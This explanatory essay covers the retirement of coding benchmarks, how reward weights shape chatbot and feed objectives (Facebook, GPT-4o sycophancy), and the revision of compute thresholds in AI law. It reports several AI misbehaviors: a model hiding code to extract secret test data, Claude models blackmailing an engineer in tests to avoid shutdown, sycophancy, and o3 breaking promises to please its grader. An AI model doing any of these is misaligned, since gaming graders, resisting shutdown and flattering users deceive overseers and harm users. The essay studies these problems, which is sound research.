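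On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

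In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description left out. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra behavior. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

These faults lower scores, while leaked answers raise them and can reveal what an unfair test requires. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description. Because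 GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the worst cases.

The 82 faulty problems found in the audit make up 16.4 percent of the test, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 percent. Yet Anthropic reported 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, according to the R&D World table from June 2026. A model with that score fails 25 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have memorized some fixes and predicted what the projects' programmers would have done in other cases. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems have errors.

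OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed less affected by leaks. The next day, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticized the choice. The discussion includes an audit of the full set. The auditor judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of all the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI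 coding test is broken* describes one task whose description called for a single space while the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes, so the share of broken tasks doesn't set a maximum score for SWE-bench Pro as it does for SWE-bench Verified.

This time OpenAI named no successor. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes three candidates: DeepSWE, which tests adding features to existing software; ProgramBench, which tests writing whole programs; and ITBench-AA, which tests diagnosing faults in computer systems. Developers have begun to use other benchmarks. The main results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026) included ProgramBench but neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still publishes results for it.

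### Carrying scores from one test to another

A new test has no results for older models, so a change of tests interrupts the record of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fill the gap by using models that took more than one test. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

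The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Only differences on the scale matter, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 1.0 and both the old and new tests have a slope of 4. A model that took both, which we can call the bridge, scored 90 percent on the old test and 20 percent on the new one. Turning the formula around gives:

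C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a

The bridge model's capability is therefore 1.0 + ln(9) ÷ 4 = 1.55. Its score of 20 percent on the new test implies that the test has a difficulty of 1.90. Models that took only one of the tests can now go on the same scale, and the formula predicts their missing scores.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 90% | 20% | 1.55 |
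| Older model | 80% | 10% (predicted) | 1.35 |
| Newer model | 97% (predicted) | 50% | 1.90 |

The newer model's actual score is lower, 50 percent compared with 80, but its capability is 0.55 units higher. That is about a year of progress among the best models at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

Like the spread that bankers added to SOFR, the link is accurate on average but can be wrong in a particular case. One number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, which Ho and colleagues take as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code. They also think the formula overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. If leaked answers raised a model's score on the old test, the formula will overestimate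 the model's capability.

When Artificial Analysis replaces some of the tests in its index, it gives the index a new version number, most recently version 5 in October 2026. The current index has nine tests. Another 14 are on the legacy list, including earlier versions of Terminal-Bench and Cognition's FrontierCode. Readers can tell from the version number that they shouldn't compare an old index score directly with a new one, but they can't use it to convert one to the other.

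Replacing even one test in an index can change which product ranks first. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its separate index of coding agents, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, and added DeepSWE in its place. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. The gain came from the change of tests rather than any improvement in Codex, which had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

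### Safety benchmarks

Developers also use benchmarks to test whether models refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth or keep secrets. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and classes 137 of their code repositories as stale. A finished test may not need new code, but someone still has to correct its faults, as the unanswered complaint about SWE-bench Pro showed. The catalogue classes only seven of the 195 benchmarks as popular, and 165 of the 195 test models only in English.

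The same metric name can mean different things on different benchmarks, which makes comparison harder. SafetyPrompts and OR-Bench both measure how often a model refuses, but SafetyPrompts uses harmful requests and OR-Bench uses safe ones, so a high rate is good on the first test and bad on the second. A "safety score" can measure whether a model withheld forbidden information, how well it adapted to a particular user's risks, or how it handled medical requests. Averaging these scores would be like averaging seconds of delay with miles of driving. Solanke gives many examples but concedes that nobody has yet counted all such conflicts in the catalogue.

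A safety score can also rise just because models are getting more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined models' results on general tests into a single capability score and measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. A more capable model may tell fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users, but the score doesn't show that any safety research worked. The test will also probably saturate as quickly as the general ones. Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to pursue goals that can be measured separately from general ability.

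Some later benchmarks are harder to pass with a trivial strategy. Solanke describes NESSiE, which pairs a case where the model should withhold information with one where it should provide it, and counts a pair only if the model gets both right. A model that refuses everything passes every withholding case but scores zero on pairs. A model that gets 90 percent right on each kind of case may get both right in as few as 80 percent of pairs. More capable models could still do better on both kinds, so NESSiE needs the same check for correlation with capability that Ren and colleagues applied to older benchmarks.

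### Why old tests stay in use

For many older models, old scores are the only ones available. To show how much a new model improves on one from 2024, a developer has to give the new model a test the older one took, or pay to run the older one again. Even when the questions are the same, the comparison may not be fair. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that lets models work on SWE-bench Verified and raised the limits on how much text they could use. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch re-ran key models and now leaves the earlier results out of its default chart.

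Old tests are also useful for advertising, since a company would rather announce a score of 95 percent than 27 percent. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro with a note about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.7's scores on three versions of SWE-bench with footnotes about memorized problems.

Buyers give vendors a reason to keep reporting old benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts that people used benchmarks to choose computers before they used them to choose algorithms. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the product, unaware that the test's own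 creators have disowned it. The survey shows that buyers look at scores, but it doesn't show how many contracts name a particular test.

Rules can also keep a benchmark in use. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it tied the test to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. Under the version in force at the time, the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A company that retires such a test needs another way to tell when a model reaches that level, and a law whose requirements depended on a model's capabilities would be harder to amend than a company's policy. So far, most benchmarks stay in use more through habit than through law, which helps explain why developers can abandon one in months.

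### Choosing flattering tests

If developers can drop a test whenever they like, they can also pick new ones on which their models happen to do well. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of ten tests is equally likely to favor either one. There is about a 95 percent chance that at least three will favor the first model, and its developer could publish only those results.

Companies can design benchmarks that favor their own models. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) connects FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, with the principles of good software engineering that guide the company's training. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's SWE-2.1 scored 41.3 percent and Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, scored 19.9. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which Cognition did not design, Kimi led by 59.7 to 50.0. This can happen without cheating, because a company tends to train its models to do the kind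 of work its test rewards. Cognition published both sets of scores, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat SWE-2.1 on both tests.

OpenAI also had a motive to withdraw its support for SWE-bench Pro. It did so soon after GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent on the test, well behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2 percent and Claude Fable 5 at 80.0 percent. But OpenAI had recommended the test five months earlier, an independent auditor had found similar faults, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped it for another reason. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model came first on Google DeepMind's own new exam.

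The objection is strongest against private tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5 percent for its previous model. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not report results for competitors' models or say how it had built or checked the test. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the tasks are fair.

Publishing results on both old and new tests for a while would make selective reporting easier to spot, and so would letting independent testers choose the tests. Keeping old tests longer would not solve the problem, because developers can tune models to a familiar test, and leaked answers give an advantage to models trained on them. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the faults reviewers found, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI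 did not publish its labels for individual problems in either audit, so other developers can't remove the 82 SWE-bench Verified problems it found faulty and recalculate their scores.

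## How is the objective of a deployed AI system changed?

Changing an AI model's objective usually means retraining it, whereas a developer can stop reporting a benchmark without changing the model. Retraining may also change the model's behavior in ways nobody planned, and people may have come to rely on the old behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, within a week. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users were still protesting eight months later.

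### Where a chatbot's objective comes from

The objective of a modern chatbot comes from several stages of training and is not contained in any single file. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has learned from large amounts of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

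Some reward signals come from people, who rate answers or pick the better of two. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers often train a reward model to predict them, or have an AI model do the rating. Automatic checks suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents affect training only through the examples and scores that developers derive from them.

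Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the field's standard formula to chatbots:

Total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step of a conversation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a flattering reply earns 1 point now and loses 2 points ten steps later, when its advice turns out badly. With γ at 0.9, the later loss counts for only about 0.7 points, so the reply still earns a positive total reward. With γ at 0.95, the loss counts for about 1.2 points and the total is negative. In practice, the developer may never hear about the bad outcome, in which case the loss is left out of the total whatever the value of γ.

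Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In coding, it often means cheating the tests instead of solving the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Flattery can be a milder form of reward hacking. If people reward answers that please them, a model can raise its score by agreeing with them.

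### How a small change of weight picks a different answer

Suppose a developer scores answers on quality and on user approval, each from 0 to 1:

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward at w = 0.38 | Reward at w = 0.42 |
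|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.748 | 0.732 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.733 | 0.747 |

The answers tie when w is 0.40, so moving w from 0.38 to 0.42 changes the winner. Training repeats this comparison many times and shifts the model toward whichever answer wins, so a lead of 0.015 can change what users normally see. On other prompts the answers tie at different weights, and most of those prompts will keep the same winner, so a general test may show little change.

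A developer can cause the same reversal by adding a new signal, without editing either weight. Suppose quality has a weight of 70 and approval 30, and the developer adds thumbs-up clicks with a weight of 20. If the clicks favor the same answers as the approval score, approval now accounts for 50 of 120 points, or about 42 percent. The flattering answer then scores higher, although nobody decided to make quality matter less.

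### Facebook's five-point reactions

Facebook's news feed ranks posts with a similar formula. The formula's weights became public in 2021 through documents that former employee Frances Haugen had shared with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

Facebook announced a new objective for its feed in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to each other, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Facebook built the first version of the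 ranking in little more than a month, according to CNN.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the point system behind Facebook's new metric, "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other. All emoji reactions, including love and anger, counted equally at first. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how Facebook later cut those weights.

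The table applies them to two invented posts. A family photo gets 300 likes and 20 love reactions, and a political post gets 50 likes and 80 angry reactions. The real formula also used comments and thousands of other signals, and ranked posts by predicted interactions.

| When | Points per love reaction | Points per angry reaction | Family photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 400 | 450 |
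| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 380 | 370 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 330 | 170 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 340 | 50 |

Facebook's staff saw the problem long before the company's last cut to the weight of angry reactions. One employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A proposal to give anger less weight circulated that July, but the company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another. The proposal came back later that year and failed again.

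Managers also judged proposed fixes to the metric by how they would affect that same metric. In 2020 Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were predicted to be shared through long chains of strangers. The company had already done this for political and health posts, and early tests showed less false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions). California had similarly judged bus lanes by how much they delayed cars.

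After Facebook set the weight on the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so this change may not account for all of the improvement. People clicked the angry reaction only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added about 3 percent to the points from likes. But they were concentrated on the posts that did the most harm, so the small total understated their effect.

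People outside the company had meanwhile adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, although his business also stood to lose traffic from the change. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but doesn't address the narrower complaint that the formula gave divisive posts an advantage.

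Adding penalties didn't reliably fix the formula either. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful. This was usually enough to bury the post, since the average score was a few hundred. But the formula had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving a billion left 500 million, so the post stayed at the top of the feed.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

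OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term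 feedback".

Three kinds of test could have stopped the release. The results of OpenAI's automated behavior tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the automated and A/B test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

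The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If flattery got more thumbs-up in training, it would probably get more in the test too, so a good test result was weak evidence that the model had become more useful.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Unlike a city that has widened a road, OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it still had the old model and controlled every copy that ChatGPT used.

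OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also promised to announce smaller updates, since it had released this one without much explanation. These changes address the failure well, but the company that wants to release the model still decides whether to release it.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

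On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, a role GPT-4o had held for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Most users lost access to GPT-4o. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored it within days for paying customers.

Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. One user who had treated it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow, and others said they had lost a friend. Users who relied on it for work had spent months learning which prompts worked, much as traffic consultants had built their methods around level of service.

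Those posts came from only 381 accounts, and more than half did not fit any of Lai's categories. Wu collected 61,846 posts through March 2026 and found that people objected, among other things, to losing access to the model and to changes made while it was still available. For example, ChatGPT had begun switching models in the middle of sensitive conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Both samples came from the campaign's own hashtag, so they cannot be used to estimate how common these views were among ChatGPT's users.

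OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had tried to preserve what people liked about the model by giving later models a warmer personality and settings for tone. Adding a fixed spread let LIBOR contracts move to a replacement rate, but no formula can transfer a model's manner to its successor, and the people who cared most about GPT-4o were the least likely to accept an approximation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found some of them making their own replacements.

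OpenAI also had a reason not to reproduce the old behavior exactly, because it meant to reduce part of what some users wanted back. According to Wu, it listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The warning deserves attention, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the people who had built their work around the model. They needed notice and time to adapt, which OpenAI did not give them in August 2025.

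Software companies could use GPT-4o for longer because OpenAI kept it in its API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version to end on October 23, 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027, as the date for the rest. But OpenAI had already removed the API's copy of the latest ChatGPT version in February, so even paying companies could not get exactly the model that ChatGPT's users had lost. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024.

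That October a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while keeping its data and methods private. Anyone with suitable computers could then keep the old behavior without OpenAI's help, as any laboratory can still use the 2009 kidney equation. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, but it couldn't roll back copies that other people run.

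### Why new rules may not produce a new model

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the April update went out, but the rewards used in training encouraged it. Rewriting the Model Spec would not have helped unless OpenAI also changed what it rewarded.

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this behavior. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more data it fell to about 1 percent.

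Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits covering other situations, so the test became less useful for finding the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

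Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice based on its constitution, worked better. This training matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the audit. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. So a written specification can change behavior in situations it doesn't cover, if the developer finds a good way to teach it.

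Anthropic tested its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking. They also found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and its own, which means it had learned the document without fully applying it to itself.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a problem that is harder to detect. A model may behave well because it follows its developer's wishes, or because it has learned to seek reward from the grader, the program that scores its answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both kinds of model behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of false documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred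 honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

They repeated this with versions from early and late in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favored finishing | Broke it when the grader favored honesty | Difference |
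|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader far more closely, even against the stated wishes of the company's leaders. It had already broken promises at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw that honesty in testing might conclude that the new objective had worked, but the honesty could disappear wherever the model expected no grader or a different one.

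These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. The researchers also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favored the grader. In a second experiment, they trained gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, to cheat on tests, and its average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points. Rewarding one kind of cheating may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, which would make its objective harder to correct later.

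### What the public records show

Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. The company often said that publishing its weights would help people game the feed. It had some grounds for this, since users had learned to post single-character comments, each worth as much as 15 likes until Facebook stopped counting them. But secrecy also prevented outsiders from noticing that Facebook's description of how it weighted reactions was wrong.

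*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a public record of such choices, called a Reward Report. Designers would record what a system optimizes, which other metrics they considered, why they chose this one and what would make them revise it. They would update the report as they learned how the system behaved in use. California's traffic studies of new buildings have no such routine follow-up.

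*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* includes a worked example on Project Flow, which uses reinforcement learning to control traffic. A reward based on average speed is a natural choice for such a system, but it would repeat the main fault of level of service. The system could raise its score by keeping pedestrians waiting, and its score wouldn't rise when someone walked to a nearby shop instead of driving. A reward report can't prevent this, but it would make the designers explain why they had left pedestrians out.

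OpenAI and Anthropic publish part of what a Reward Report would contain. OpenAI has released dated versions of its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution for Claude with a much longer one in January 2026. Readers can compare versions to see whether a company has changed, for instance, its rules on honesty or sensitive topics. They can also compare a model's behavior with the published text, as OpenAI did when it admitted that flattery went against its Model Spec.

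The documents don't include the weights on different reward signals, the training examples, or the scores that each version of a model received. OpenAI could add the thumbs-up signal in April 2025 without changing the Model Spec, so the Spec's revision history would not have shown the change. OpenAI later disclosed the signal but not its weight. Anthropic's experiments show that such details can matter a lot. Kutasov and colleagues kept the same constitution but left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the example answers to fit it more closely, and misconduct on their tests rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

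## How can a safety threshold written into AI law be revised?

The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, a state department can recommend a change, but the legislature has to pass a bill to make it. AI companies can rewrite the thresholds in their own safety policies whenever they choose. Lawmakers may have to act soon, because the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a poorer guide to what the model can do.

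### Why lawmakers count operations

A compute threshold places legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). This has practical advantages. Developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply, because they budget for computing before they start a large training run. A count also leaves less room for argument than a judgment about how dangerous a model is. For years, the models that took the most computing to train were also generally the most capable.

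The usual estimate, which danielxmed uses in *Scaling Laws*, is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. According to Lockwood, Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10^23 operations, which is a seventeenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

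A regulator who can inspect a data center but not the model can count the chips to estimate how much computation went into training. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If 30,000 of them run at 40 percent of that speed for 120 days, they do about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

### Who can change the number?

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose risks across the European market. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks despite its size, but the Commission may reject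 the argument. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted in the original law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Act directs the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, but sets no schedule for reviewing it.

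California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

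The table applies these definitions to three invented companies. The duties follow the bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue last year | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each frontier model |
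| New lab | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | Publish a shorter transparency report |
| Efficient lab | 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | None |

A safety framework explains how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the committee describes as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The penalty for breaking the law can reach $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

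The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the three definitions. It must consult the public and consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of the state law. But the definitions don't change until the legislature acts. A California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation it was based on.

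Legislators had considered giving an agency more power. SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had the state's Government Operations Agency update its definition every year by regulation, according to LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations. There was some reason for the change, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 and could have decided whom the office could sue. Still, the same legislature had let a state office choose the replacement for level of service under SB 743, and the AI threshold is likely to go out of date much faster.

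New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and their legislatures can also amend the definitions with another bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If only California changed its threshold, a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not in another.

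### Is training compute still a good proxy?

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took considerably fewer, and Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The disclosure weakens 10^26 operations as a legal test, though Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

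Signs of this appeared before California passed its law. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of its leading models, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger. The legislators who chose 10^26 that September were probably counting on that growth too.

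SB 53 may still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A company could therefore release a leading model below the threshold without publishing a report. Training in stages would not keep a model below the threshold, since SB 53 adds later training to the original total. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold after another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

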